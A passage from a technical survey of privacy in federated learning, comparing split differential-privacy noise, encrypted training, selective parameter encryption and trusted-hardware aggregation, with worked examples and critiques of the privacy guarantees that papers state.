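With 1,000 clients and an allowance for 100 dropouts and 100 colluding clients, each share grows from 0.032σ to 0.035σ. If every client is present and honest, the noise in the sum is 1.12σ. Protection against 999 colluding clients requires each client to add the full σ, which raises the total to 31.6σ, the same as with local noise. For three hospitals that each add the full σ, the total is only 1.73σ, so planning for the worst case is practical in a small consortium.

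Capano and colleagues measured how much this precaution reduces accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits, with 100 clients per round and a network of about 90,000 parameters. Federated training without noise reached 92.3% accuracy. The first row of the table shows the result when clients add no extra noise to allow for collusion, in which case the total noise is the same as when one party draws it once.

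| Noise | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn once for the sum | 87.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| Shares that tolerate 50 colluders | 80.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Shares that tolerate 99 colluders | 15.2% | 47.5% | 72.7% |
| Full local noise | 39.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% |

Tolerating 50 colluders lowers accuracy by two to three percentage points at ε = 3 or 8, a loss many designers would accept. Tolerating 99 gives lower accuracy than local noise at the two lower values of ε. Most of the gradient-perturbing federated designs in their review don't allow for collusion, so their stated ε holds only if no client helps the server.

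Dropouts are easier to handle than collusion because the protocol can compensate once the server knows who has left. Kairouz and colleagues point out that the server can add the missing noise to the sum before it releases the model. After 100 dropouts, it would add noise of size 0.316σ to restore the total to σ. Anyone who sees only the released model then faces the full σ, but the server knows the noise it added and so still faces only 0.949σ.

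*Dordis* (2022) also protects clients from the server, by having them add excess noise that the server later removes. Suppose four clients want a total variance of 1 and plan to tolerate one dropout. Each adds noise with variance 1/3, the sum of two independent parts with variances 1/4 and 1/12. If one client drops out, the other three supply exactly 3 × 1/3 = 1. If nobody does, the total is 4/3, and each client sends the server the seed from which it generated the smaller part. The server regenerates the four smaller parts and subtracts them, which leaves 4 × 1/4 = 1. The clients also secret-share these seeds beforehand, so the removal still works if a client disappears partway through. The total is exact as long as the number of dropouts stays within the planned tolerance. However, the clients must agree on who dropped out, because a server that hides a dropout could persuade the other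 three to send their seeds, and removing their smaller parts would leave a variance of only 3/4.

A minimum group size protects clients when dropouts exceed that tolerance. If only one of 1,000 clients remains, its update carries just 0.032σ of noise, so the clients should refuse to unmask a sum with too few survivors. This rule has to apply to every partial sum the server can see. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) describes a dropout pattern that leaves a single client in one aggregate and exposes a segment of that client's update. The count must also exclude fake clients, because the server knows their noise.

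Other protocols prevent clients from knowing the noise they contribute. Each client can receive several encrypted noise terms from other clients and have one selected without learning which. Capano and colleagues found this method only in systems that add noise once, to a finished model, because repeating it every round takes too many resources. Several servers can instead generate the noise jointly under encryption, so none of them learns it. In their test, this raised the time for one training batch from 0.25 to 3.11 seconds.

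### A guarantee that depends on the encryption

A single noise share gives its sender almost no protection. Suppose σ = C, so that the sum has μ = 1. If someone removes the mask from one client's message, the noise on it is only 0.032σ and μ is about 32. An attacker could then almost always tell whether the client sent a particular full-length update or nothing. With full local noise, μ for the same message would still be 1.

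Differential privacy normally holds against attackers with any amount of computing power. Here it therefore weakens to computational differential privacy, which covers only attackers who cannot break the cryptography. The designer adds the probability of breaking it to δ. Capano and colleagues call the effect negligible at typical security levels, where that probability is about 2⁻¹²⁸. This is correct as long as the underlying mathematical problem stays hard. If someone later breaks the key agreement, stored messages lose nearly all their protection, so designers who split the noise have more reason to combine elliptic-curve keys with ML-KEM than those who use local noise.

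### From the first experiments to correlated shares

In 2021, Kairouz and colleagues tested their procedure on handwriting from 3,400 people and posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. The models had between one and five million parameters, and most experiments used 60 or 100 clients per round. With 16 bits or fewer per value, the results essentially matched those of a trusted server adding continuous Gaussian noise. But at 12 bits, training a model to predict the tags of Stack Overflow posts failed at every privacy level except the weakest, ε = 15.

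These experiments showed that splitting the noise need not reduce accuracy, but they gave weaker evidence of privacy against the server. The reported values of ε include the privacy gained from random sampling, and Kairouz and colleagues acknowledge that sampling does not help against the server, which usually knows who took part. The published ε therefore applies to someone who sees only the models, although splitting the noise was meant to protect people from the server. In the handwriting experiment, each person took part in 44 of the 1,500 rounds on average. Against a server that records who took part in each round, the total μ is thus about √44 ≈ 6.6 times the value for one round, with no reduction for sampling.

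The large-scale test shows that good accuracy required weak privacy at the time. With 1,000 clients per round, a noise multiplier of 0.07 kept next-word accuracy at around 25.2%. Even a multiplier of 0.3 gave ε of about 234, and ε fell to about 10 only at a multiplier of 0.5. Split noise performed as well as central noise in each case, so splitting the noise did not cause the tradeoff between accuracy and privacy.

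Central noise then improved further, because a server that stores its earlier noise can cancel part of it in later rounds. Clients cannot easily do the same, because those who drew the noise in round 10 may be offline in round 11, and nobody else should know what they drew. *DMM* (Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, 2024), a system presented at the 2025 ICML conference, has each group of clients pass its noise and updates to the next group as secret shares, which no small set of clients can read. The new group combines the inherited shares with its own updates and fresh noise, and the server can reconstruct only the finished combination.

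On next-word prediction with Stack Overflow posts, this was 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than independent discrete Gaussian shares and about as accurate as the best central methods. With groups of 64 clients, ordinary secure aggregation requires 16.2 megabytes of communication per client per round. The new protocol adds a handover that requires 25.1 megabytes with a simple cancellation schedule and 4.68 gigabytes with the optimal one. Phones could handle the simple schedule but hardly the optimal one. Passing on the shares in a straightforward way would need 11.4 gigabytes for the simple schedule and 2.13 terabytes for the optimal one.

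The protocol tolerates dropouts and malicious clients as long as the two groups together stay clearly below half of all clients. Malicious clients can shift the result but cannot reduce its privacy. Bienstock and colleagues note that their guarantee is computational, meaning it holds only against attackers with limited computing power.

### Full local noise under secret sharing

*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, from April 2026, presents a system called DDP-SA. Despite the system's name, each client adds the full amount of noise rather than a share of it. The client clips the gradient of every record, sums the results, adds Laplace noise (from a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian) and divides by its number of records. It then splits the noisy gradient into random-looking shares and sends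 them to several intermediate servers. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and a parameter server combines the subtotals into the sum of the noisy gradients.

If each client has already added enough noise to protect its own records, that guarantee does not depend on the sharing. The paper's privacy theorem treats the aggregation as post-processing, so it gives the same ε as local noise alone. The sharing does hide the individual noisy updates from the parameter server. With six clients, the server sees only a sum that carries √6 ≈ 2.4 times the noise of one client. This improves privacy against a server that cannot see the individual messages, but the theorem's ε does not reflect the improvement.

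Hiding the messages also matters because the local guarantee weakens during training. The experiments used ε = 0.1 per round and took 2,436 rounds to converge. Under the paper's composition formula, with an added δ of 10⁻⁴, the total ε is about 47. At that level the formal guarantee is very weak, and much of the practical protection against the parameter server comes from secret sharing.

The local noise still protects a client's update if the sharing fails. DDP-SA relies on splitting updates into shares instead of encrypting connections, so an attacker who controls all the intermediate servers or taps all the links can reconstruct a client's update. The reconstructed update still carries its full noise, whereas a small noise share would have left it almost unprotected. Using both protections makes sense for a designer who expects the sharing to fail at some point and can tolerate the loss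 of accuracy.

The paper also reports better accuracy for DDP-SA than for local noise alone. At ε = 0.1, DDP-SA explained 96.7% of the variation in the test data, compared with 93.6% for local noise. The design does not explain this gap, because both versions use the same clipping, noise and optimiser, and the shares add up to the same noisy sum, apart from rounding at the tenth decimal place. The difference probably comes from the random noise or the implementation. The task was also tiny, with a three-parameter model learning y = x₁ + x₂ + 1 from artificial data held by two to six clients. The clipping bound was the median gradient length in the training data. With real records, choosing the bound this way would reveal information that the stated ε does not cover.

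The obvious improvement is for each client to add only a share of the noise, which would reduce the total. Six clients could together supply the Laplace noise of one client if each added the difference of two suitably scaled gamma-distributed numbers, because six such differences sum to Laplace noise. The system would then need a way to handle dropouts, which it currently lacks.

### Noise that cancels

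Some protocols add noise to each client's update and remove all of it from the sum. *FedNSA* (Wen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) does this to avoid the overhead of conventional secure aggregation on phones. It uses encryption to correlate the noise across clients and a multi-party computation to cancel it at the server.

Noise that cancels exactly gives the sum, and any model computed from it, no differential privacy. The three hospitals have the values 5, 7 and 9, and they add the noise 6, −2 and −4, which sums to zero. They send 11, 5 and 5, and the server gets the exact total, 21. If one more patient raises the small hospital's value from 5 to 6, the total is always 22. The total contains no randomness to hide the change, so, as in the earlier example with 290 and 291, only δ = 1 satisfies the definition of differential privacy.

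Noise that cancels in the sum acts as a mask, but it may hide individual messages less well than a uniform mask does. Bell-shaped noise makes messages near the true value more likely than others, so each message leaks a little unless the noise is very large. Differential privacy can reasonably measure this leak, but the resulting ε applies to the individual message in transit. A designer can check any such scheme by computing the sum with and without the noise. If the two results are always identical, the model needs separate noise that remains in the sum.

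*Efficiently Achieving Secure Model Training and Secure Aggregation* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses two kinds of noise. Each pair of clients shares large noise terms that cancel in the sum, and every client adds a small independent term that does not cancel. The large terms protect each client's message from the server. Only the independent terms protect the released model, because only they remain in the sum. The sum is as accurate as if the noise had been added centrally.

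Their scheme is called "bidirectional" because it also hides the model from the clients during training. The server multiplies the weights by secret random factors before sending them out. In a network with ReLU functions, tripling all the weights that lead into a neuron triples its output, and dividing the outgoing weights by three restores the original result. The clients can therefore train on a disguised model, whose last layer also contains added noise. They return their gradients with some correction terms, which the server uses to recover the true gradients.

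In the earlier method that Yang and colleagues build on, the server could recover each client's exact gradient in this way. If a client adds noise to its gradient, the recovery step also multiplies that noise by the secret factor. A factor of 0.1 would shrink the noise to a tenth of its size, and the client could not correct for this because it doesn't have the factor. Yang and colleagues therefore designed the server's factors and the clients' noise together, so that the noise has the right size after recovery.

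At ε = 1, the reported accuracy loss relative to unprotected training is less than 6%, compared with up to 20% for three earlier schemes that protect both sides. Those schemes also needed about 200 to more than 1,000 times as long to reach a given accuracy. The guarantee assumes that the server chooses its factors as prescribed and that everyone follows the protocol. Clients who collude with the server can reveal the noise they share with a target, and if enough of them do, only the target's small independent term protects its message.

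## Using encryption and noise on different training stages or parameters

Noise shares add some noise to every parameter in every round. Designers have tried two ways to use less noise. One is to train the model entirely under encryption and add noise only to what they release, such as predictions or the finished model. The other is to encrypt a small set of sensitive parameters and either add noise to the rest or send the rest unprotected. Both reportedly give better accuracy than noise alone, but it is harder to determine how much privacy the remaining noise guarantees.

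### Training a model that nobody can read

In *POSEIDON* (2020), Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues describe a system for groups such as hospital consortia, in which no party sees the model during or after training. The parties encrypt with a shared public key, and decryption requires all of them. Each training step works as follows:

1. One party sends the encrypted weights to the others.
2. Each party combines its own unencrypted records with the encrypted weights, layer by layer, and obtains an encrypted gradient that it cannot read.
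3. The parties add up their encrypted gradients.
4. The first party uses the encrypted sum to update the encrypted weights.

CKKS can only add and multiply, so the parties replace functions such as ReLU with polynomials. Finding the largest of several values is especially awkward, and a layer that does this took 2.08 seconds, compared with 0.33 seconds for one that averages them. Each multiplication also uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity, and after a few multiplications the parties must refresh it. They convert the ciphertext into secret shares and encrypt these again, which takes ten parties 0.09 seconds but requires all of them to be online.

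With ten parties, the system trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits in 1.4 hours and reached 89.9% accuracy. The same distributed training without encryption reached 90.6%. Collaboration helps most when each party has little data. On photographs of house numbers split among 50 parties, the encrypted model reached 67.8%, while models trained by single parties averaged 35.1%. Larger tasks take much longer, with training on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs taking an estimated 175 hours with 50 parties.

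The parties also need to know when to stop training. Sav and colleagues suggest computing the model's average error on held-out records under encryption and decrypting only that number. This partly answers the earlier objection about monitoring, although it doesn't show which party has poor data. An average over many records reveals little, but without added noise it has no formal privacy guarantee.

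### Noise on every prediction

The model stays encrypted after training. A user encrypts a record, one of the parties runs it through the model, and all the parties together re-encrypt the prediction so that only the user can read it. The user never sees the weights but can still try membership inference on the predictions. Sav and colleagues treat such attacks as outside their threat model. They suggest limiting the number of queries and adding noise to each prediction, but do not specify ε and δ.

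A simple calculation shows why that choice is difficult. Suppose the model predicts the probability of a disease and, in the worst case, one hospital's data could change the prediction from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 then gives μ = 1, or ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, for a single answer, and already makes that answer nearly useless. After four answers, μ is 2 and ε is 10. With a standard deviation of 10, the system could give 100 answers before μ reached 1, but each answer would be too noisy to be useful.

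This guarantee holds no matter how the parties trained the model, because a probability is always between 0 and 1. One hospital's influence on a prediction is usually much smaller than that full range, but the designer has to prove a smaller limit on this influence to use less noise with the same guarantee.

### Noisy copies for inspection and release

In October 2026, Yıldırım and colleagues at Sabancı University proposed adding the noise to the model instead of the predictions. Training runs under encryption, as in POSEIDON. In each round, a server picks some of the clients and adds up their encrypted models. When the clients want to inspect the model, the server copies it, adds Gaussian noise to the encrypted copy and sends it to them. All the clients decrypt the copy together and can test it as they like. Training continues from the noiseless original. After the last round, the server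 adds noise to the final model and the clients decrypt it for general use.

The experiments used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits sorted by writer. Each of 100 clients held one writer's samples, and five clients took part in each of the 500 rounds. In the noise-only baseline, every client adds noise with standard deviation σ to its model before sending it, and the next round starts from the noisy average. The encrypted versions add as much noise as that average contains (standard deviation about σ/√5), but only to the copies that the clients decrypt.

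| σ | Design | Test loss | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Noise in every round, no encryption | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| 0.02 | Encrypted training, noisy copy every round | 0.86 | 8.43 |
| 0.02 | Encrypted training, noisy final model only | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| 0.07 | Noise in every round, no encryption | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| 0.07 | Encrypted training, noisy final model only | 1.09 | 4.32 |

Lower loss is better, and a model that gave all 62 characters the same probability would score 4.13. At σ = 0.07, the baseline model has to learn while receiving new noise 500 times, whereas the encrypted model receives noise once. The baseline also exposes more, because the other 99 clients could collude to isolate the target's own noisy model in each of the roughly 25 rounds it joined. With encrypted training, they would see only the final average. The target's model makes up a fifth of the last average it joined,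 so noise of 0.031 on that average corresponds to 0.16 on the target's model, compared with 0.07 in the baseline.

Noise alone could probably achieve a test loss below 2.37. The baseline neither clips the updates nor correlates its noise between rounds, and both techniques can improve the balance between privacy and accuracy.

Yıldırım and colleagues also did not run the encryption, because their privacy estimates required 4,000 training runs, which would have been impractical under encryption. In a separate simulation, the polynomial approximations and CKKS errors raised the loss slightly in early rounds and hardly at all later.

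The design relies on the server to keep its noise secret. If the server colludes with 99 clients, they can subtract the noise and recover the last client's update exactly. To guard against this, Yıldırım and colleagues have the clients supply encrypted noise shares. All 100 clients must contribute, including those not taking part in the round. Otherwise, when the honest client sits out a round, the colluders could remove all the noise from that round's model and study what the client's earlier updates left behind. With 99 colluders, only the honest client's share stays secret, so the noise protecting that client is a tenth of what an honest server would provide.

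### Why the estimated ε is not a guarantee

The values of ε in the table are estimated from attacks. The attacker knows everyone else's data and has two candidate datasets for the target client. It measures how well the released models fit one candidate, compares the result with practice runs, and guesses which dataset the client used. A statistical model then converts the error rates of these guesses into an estimate of ε. A better attack could produce a higher estimate.

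These estimates may be too low. Raising σ from 0.02 to 0.07 increases the noise on the final model 3.5-fold. If only that noise hid the client, ε would fall at least 3.5-fold, from 6.02 to 1.7 or less, but the estimate fell only to 4.32. Some of the measured protection at the lower noise level may therefore come from the random choice of clients and training batches, or from the weakness of the attack.

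The figure of 8.43 for inspection in every round is also open to doubt, because the tested attack averages the errors of the noisy model copies rather than the copies themselves. Late in training the model changes little, so an attacker could average 100 successive copies and reduce the noise roughly tenfold.

A formal ε for the final model requires a limit on how far one client can move it. Clipping every update to length at most C does not give a useful limit on its own. Removing a client changes the average directly in the rounds it joined, and it also changes the model from which the other clients train later, so their updates change too. In the worst case, the average update changes by 2C in every round. After 500 rounds, the models trained with and without the client could be 1,000C apart, and μ = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 1,000C on every parameter.

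Adding noise in every round gives a far better formal result. If the client takes part in exactly 25 rounds, noise of 5C on each round's sum gives μ = √25 / 5 = 1. Dividing the sum by the five clients leaves noise of C on each round's average, which accumulates to about 22C over 500 rounds. The knock-on effects need no separate limit, because the other clients train on a model that already contains noise.

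Tighter limits for noise at release depend on whether training shrinks or magnifies small differences. For a single parameter w with error ½aw², a gradient step of size η multiplies both w and the gap between two versions of w by 1 − ηa. If a is positive and the steps are small, the gap shrinks and a client's early influence fades. This holds for simple models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so designers can calculate useful limits for them. The error of a neural network also curves downwards in some directions, where a is negative and the gap grows. A gap that grows by 1% per round is about 145 times as large after 500 rounds.

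A designer can always enforce a limit by clipping the finished model to some length B, because two clipped models are at most 2B apart. For μ = 1, however, the noise on each parameter would then be twice the maximum length of the whole model.

Yıldırım and colleagues do not claim a formal limit. They argue that theoretical bounds often require so much noise that it ruins the model, and their algorithms include no clipping step. At σ = 0.07, the final noise of 0.031 would give μ = 1 only if no client could move the model's vector of roughly 870,000 parameters a distance of more than 0.031, and nothing in the design ensures this. The experiment is good evidence that adding noise at the end harms accuracy less than adding it in every round, but a hospital could not use it to guarantee its patients ε = 4.32.

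### Encrypting only the sensitive parameters

Training under encryption is slow, so other designs encrypt only part of each update. In *FedML-HE* (2023), Jin, Yao and colleagues choose this part once, before training. Each client measures how much each parameter's gradient would change if the labels of the client's training examples changed. It encrypts these scores and sends them to the server, which adds them up without decrypting them. The parameters with the highest totals form a mask that all clients use. In each round, the clients encrypt the parameters in the mask and send the rest unencrypted, optionally with added noise.

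The encryption overhead is nearly proportional to the share of parameters encrypted. Jin and colleagues report that this overhead fell about tenfold for the image model ResNet-50 and up to fortyfold for the language model BERT.

In *SelectiveShield* (2025), Li, Yan and Liu choose the parameters again in every round and add noise to most of the others:

1. Each client squares the gradient of every parameter, which gives an estimate of its Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the data bear on that parameter. It rescales the scores within each layer to run from 0 to 1.
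2. It marks the parameters that score above a threshold τ.
3. The clients compare their marks. If a large enough share of them marked a parameter, they all encrypt it.
4. If a client marked a parameter but too few others did, it keeps its own version and sends nothing for it.
5. It clips the remaining parameters, adds Gaussian noise and sends them in the clear.

One server adds up the updates, and a second, trusted server decrypts the encrypted sum and sends the combined model to the clients.

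With 20 clients and a stated ε of 1, SelectiveShield reached up to 58.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.8% for noise on everything and 57.1% for FedML-HE. On CIFAR-100, it reached 41.6%, compared with 24.5% and 27.0%. Li and colleagues searched over many settings and report the best, and accuracy depended heavily on the choice. In 6 of the 48 combinations they list for CIFAR-100, it was between 1.0% and 1.3%, about what guessing among 100 classes would achieve. Encrypting fewer parameters saves time only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, encrypting 32% of them took 23.5 seconds, and encrypting 0.08% still took 6.4 seconds.

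*ParaAegis* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) instead selects parameters by how much they change. Each client sends the server an encrypted list of the parameters that changed most during local training, say the top 10%. The server counts these lists as votes and returns the parameters chosen most often. The clients encrypt these parameters, and they clip the others and add noise to them. They can also encrypt a smaller share each round, because large early updates set the direction of training and small later ones tolerate noise better.

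The main experiment trained ResNet-18 on ten classes of photographs with ten clients, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. These results are for data spread evenly among the clients:

| Protection | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 3,571 s |
| Noise on all parameters | 20.3% | 3,007 s |
| 1% encrypted, noise on the rest | 67.9% | 6,149 s |
| 10% encrypted, noise on the rest | 75.6% | 7,776 s |
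| 20% encrypted, noise on the rest | 77.5% | 9,530 s |
| All encrypted, no noise | 81.1% | 18,527 s |

Starting the encrypted share at 10% and shrinking it by 1% per round cut the time to 6,238 seconds and the accuracy to 74.5%. Accuracy depended heavily on which changes were selected. In a shorter run with 10% encrypted, choosing the largest changes gave 63.6% accuracy, choosing at random gave 15.8%, and choosing the smallest gave 12.4%. Agreement becomes harder with more clients, and accuracy fell from 72.5% with 5 clients to 48.1% with 50.

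### What the selection reveals

The list of sensitive parameters depends on private data. In a language model, the list can reveal words a client used, just as the gradient can.

FedML-HE hides the individual scores, but the server can see which parameters arrive encrypted, and this reveals something about the clients as a group. In SelectiveShield, the clients exchange their own marks in every round, and the gaps in an update show which parameters its sender withheld. These parameters matter to that client and to few others. If the name of a rare disease occurs in only one hospital's records, the gap could reveal it. The client could prevent this by filling the gaps with zeros before adding the noise.

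Wu and colleagues encrypt the clients' lists of chosen parameters because plain lists would leak information. However, the server must match votes for the same parameter, so equal votes must produce equal ciphertexts. The server can then see which clients chose similar sets of parameters, and a single client that knows the code can decode everyone's votes for the server. None of the three designs includes the privacy loss from selecting parameters in its ε. Choosing the parameters with public data, or always encrypting the same layers, would avoid the problem.

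### What an attacker can do with the rest

If the client in the earlier linear-layer example encrypts only the bias gradient, an attacker can still tell from the row of weight gradients, (1.0, −0.5), that the patient's record is a multiple of (2, −1). Every active neuron has such a row, so the client has to encrypt part of each one. Even then, the unencrypted columns reveal the other attributes.

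Jin and colleagues tested their parameter selection on a small image network, using the attack from *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019). Encrypting the top 10% of parameters stopped the attack, whereas a random selection had to cover 42.5%. For BERT, encrypting the top 30% protected text better than encrypting a random 75%. They generally recommend encrypting the top 30% along with the first and last layers, which makes sense given how directly a first linear layer can leak data.

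The selection is clearly better than chance, but the image test used an early attack by Zhu and colleagues. They found that removing part of the gradient was the most effective defence that left the training settings unchanged, and encrypting a parameter effectively removes it from the server's view. A server that knows which parameters are encrypted can try a stronger attack that compares only the visible ones.

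Li and colleagues turned off the noise and tried to recover the labels in a client's data. When clients encrypted 4.9% of the parameters and withheld another 1%, the attack scored 0.4 at identifying which labels were present. Lowering the encrypted share to 2.3%, with 1% still withheld, raised the score to 0.9, close to the 1.0 it reached with no protection. These results don't cover attacks that reconstruct images.

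Two later papers are cautious about the evidence as a whole. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) notes that many ways of ranking parameters are rules of thumb or have been tested only on smaller models. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) describes the existing studies as almost entirely empirical, with little theory behind their privacy claims.

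### What the stated ε leaves out

In both SelectiveShield and ParaAegis, ε covers only the parameters that carry noise. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the encrypted part uses almost none of the privacy budget because nobody can read it without the key. The server cannot read it, but the clients decrypt the sum of the encrypted part in every round and include it in the model. Because this sum is computed from private data without added noise, it has no meaningful differential privacy guarantee.

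The proof in *ParaAegis* relies on parallel composition, a rule under which the total ε is the largest of the separate values instead of their sum. That rule applies only when each computation uses different people's data. In *ParaAegis*, the encrypted and noisy parameters come from the same records, so the ε values must be summed, and the encrypted parameters, which have no added noise, remove the privacy guarantee.

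FedML-HE's privacy theorem has the same gap. It assigns ε = 0 to encrypted parameters and adds up the ε values of the rest, which carry noise. If the parameters' sensitivities are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, encrypting the most sensitive share p reduces the total to (1 − p)² of its original value. Encrypting 30% therefore reduces ε to 0.49 of its original value, or roughly half, though Jin and colleagues describe the improvement as orders of magnitude. The theorem also requires ranking parameters by how far one person's data can move them, but the system ranks them by their response to changed labels.

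In ParaAegis, encrypting the most informative 1% of the parameters raised accuracy from 20.3% to 67.9% because those parameters no longer carried any noise. Without that noise, the formal protection against a fellow client or a user of the finished model is no better than with encryption alone, which reached 81.1% accuracy. The remaining advantage over encryption alone is that updates can be hidden from the server faster. The stated ε can apply to a server that never sees the decrypted model, provided that the choice of which parameters to encrypt reveals nothing and nobody breaks the encryption.

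To protect against everyone else, the clients also have to clip the encrypted part and add noise shares to it. With Gaussian noise, the overall μ² is the sum of the two parts' μ², so μ = 0.71 for each part gives μ = 1 overall. Ten clients can split the noise on the encrypted part, while each must add the full amount to the part it sends unencrypted. At the same clipping bound and μ, the encrypted sum therefore contains 3.2 times less noise than the unencrypted one. This helps much less than adding no noise to the encrypted part, so ParaAegis would probably lose much of its reported accuracy.

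## Running aggregation and noise in trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment can compute the exact sum, add the full noise once and release only the noisy result. That result is as accurate as one from an honest server, and the clients don't have to split the noise or compute on ciphertexts. But they have to trust the processor, and they need evidence that it is running the right program.

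### How a client checks the program

Attestation provides that evidence by fingerprinting each program with a cryptographic hash, which changes if even one line of code changes. When a TEE starts, the processor fingerprints the first program it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer certifies. That program then fingerprints and certifies the next one, and so on up to the application and its public encryption key.

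In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Eichner, Ramage and colleagues at Google use attestation to control what happens to data after upload. Their design relies on a "ledger", a program in a TEE that holds the decryption keys:

1. The phone downloads the ledger's attestation report, its public key and an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the data, their privacy settings and how often they may use each upload.
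2. The phone checks all of these and sends nothing if a check fails.
3. It encrypts its data with a fresh key, encrypts that key for the ledger, and binds the policy to the upload so that nobody can replace it later.
4. When a processing program in another TEE asks for the key, the ledger checks that program's attestation against the policy. It releases the key only to a listed program with uses remaining.
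5. The processing programs encrypt their intermediate results under the same rules. Only the last step, which adds the noise, may release anything unencrypted.

The phone needs to check only the ledger and can go offline before processing starts. One example policy allows a single noisy sum with ε ≤ 1 and δ ≤ 10⁻¹⁵.

The number of times each upload can be used must be limited, because an operator who could repeat a sum with fresh noise could average most of the noise away. The operator could also compare a sum that includes one phone with a sum that leaves it out, or submit 50 copies of the same upload so that the noise is far too small to hide it. The ledger keeps its record of past uses in the same memory as the decryption keys, so an operator who restarts it to erase the record also loses the keys needed to read the data.

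Fake clients are much less of a problem here than with noise shares. The program adds all the noise itself, so the guarantee for a real client holds even if every other client is fake.

### What outsiders can verify

A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so Google publishes the source code with instructions for a reproducible build, one that always produces the same binary. Anyone can compile the code and compare fingerprints.

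The operator might still show one phone a different policy from everyone else's. To prevent this, phones accept only ledger programs and policies that appear in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. An independent non-profit organisation runs the log. Anyone watching it, even without a participating phone, can find every program that could process anyone's data and check how it clips, how much noise it adds and how often it may run.

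Some of the code can stay secret without weakening the differential privacy guarantee. The guarantee covers any change to one person's data, so a secret function can transform that data before clipping, as long as it processes one person at a time and keeps no state between people. A function with access to everyone's data could copy one person's record into all the outputs, and the noise would no longer hide that record.

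Outsiders cannot verify when the data expire, because the ledger that deletes old keys has no trusted clock and an operator could supply times that lag behind the real time. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes expiry as "best-effort". Publishing the code also helps only if someone competent reads it. Phones could require an independent auditor's signature on each program, but the production system that Eichner and colleagues describe did not do so.

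### Google's keyboard system of September 2026

Meta's Papaya system, published in 2022, used TEEs to add up updates that phones had computed, but outsiders could not verify its server programs. Google first used its own design for analytics. Cheu and colleagues describe a version that can run a language model inside a TEE to classify text and then releases only noisy counts. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues extended the design to training models for the Android keyboard.

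In Google's earlier keyboard system, phones computed gradients throughout training. Now each phone uploads its encrypted training data once, and TEEs on the server train the model. A root TEE runs the published training program and distributes the gradient computations to worker TEEs after checking their attestation. Fourteen machines were enough for the reported experiments. The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, and much larger ones may need graphics processors that support the same protections.

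Collecting the data first lets the program schedule its use far better. DP-FTRL, the training method with correlated noise, needs less noise when each phone takes part rarely and at long intervals. The earlier system used a six-day timer but could not control which phones were idle and charging when a round began. For an English model, the new system had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so it could run for about 1,800 rounds before reusing any. Over 5,000 rounds, no phone had to take part more than three times.

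| | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: devices that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Japanese model: time spent reaching them | 38 days | about 6 days, before training |
| English model: most rounds per device, out of 5,000 | 8 | 3 |
| English model: fewest rounds between a device's turns | 561 | 1,822 |
| English model: noise multiplier needed for the same privacy | 9.54 | 5.16 |
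| Live test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Live test: privacy budget (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Live test: equivalent ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 | 4.1 |

Daly and colleagues report privacy as zCDP (zero-concentrated differential privacy), which equals μ²/2 for Gaussian noise. The last row converts it to ε. Their threefold smaller budget lowered μ from 1.13 to 0.66 and ε by a little less than half. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the strongest possible attacker could detect 4.7% of participants, down from 11.6%. This improvement is substantial, but less than "three times smaller" suggests.

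The live test compared English models on 3.5 million devices each. Typing speed and the share of words that users modified stayed about the same, so Google used the gain to strengthen privacy. It could instead have added less noise to improve accuracy while keeping the earlier privacy level. Daly and colleagues tested only one configuration per model, so better settings may exist.

The wider device coverage may also make the models more representative. During training of the earlier Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 24% contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, had a better chance of being included. The new system trained on every upload that arrived before training started, and interruptions rarely stopped a phone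 from uploading.

After a crash, the operator must not receive a second noisy version of the same round's model. Suppose the program releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206. It may resume from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because it would then release the round 200 model again with different noise. The key service stores the information needed to enforce this.

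The operator can still see which encrypted uploads are used in each round, so random sampling cannot count as protection in the privacy analysis. Hiding which uploads are used would lower the provable ε without adding noise.

### Clients as auditors

The ledger's record of past uses must survive crashes, and a dishonest server must not be able to roll it back. Google keeps copies in the memory of several TEEs, which agree on every change. This requires a fairly large amount of trusted code, and the record is lost if too many of the TEEs fail at once. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2026) proposes an alternative for DP-FTRL that needs only one server with a TEE, which clients audit.

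Their design addresses what they call a forking attack. If a TEE saves its encrypted state to disk, the server can start two copies from the same point, and both will add the same noise in the next round. Suppose that noise is 3 and the target's value is 9. The server runs one copy with the target and many fake clients that send zero, and gets 12. It runs the other with only the fake clients, and gets 3. Subtracting the two results cancels the noise and reveals the target's exact value.

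Saving nothing doesn't solve the problem either. The server could tell honest clients that the TEE had crashed, then secretly continue the run with fake ones. Because the noise is correlated between rounds, the extra results would reveal more about the noise that protected the honest clients in earlier rounds.

In the auditing design, each round works as follows:

1. The server starts a TEE and loads a chain of signed records showing who took part in every earlier round.
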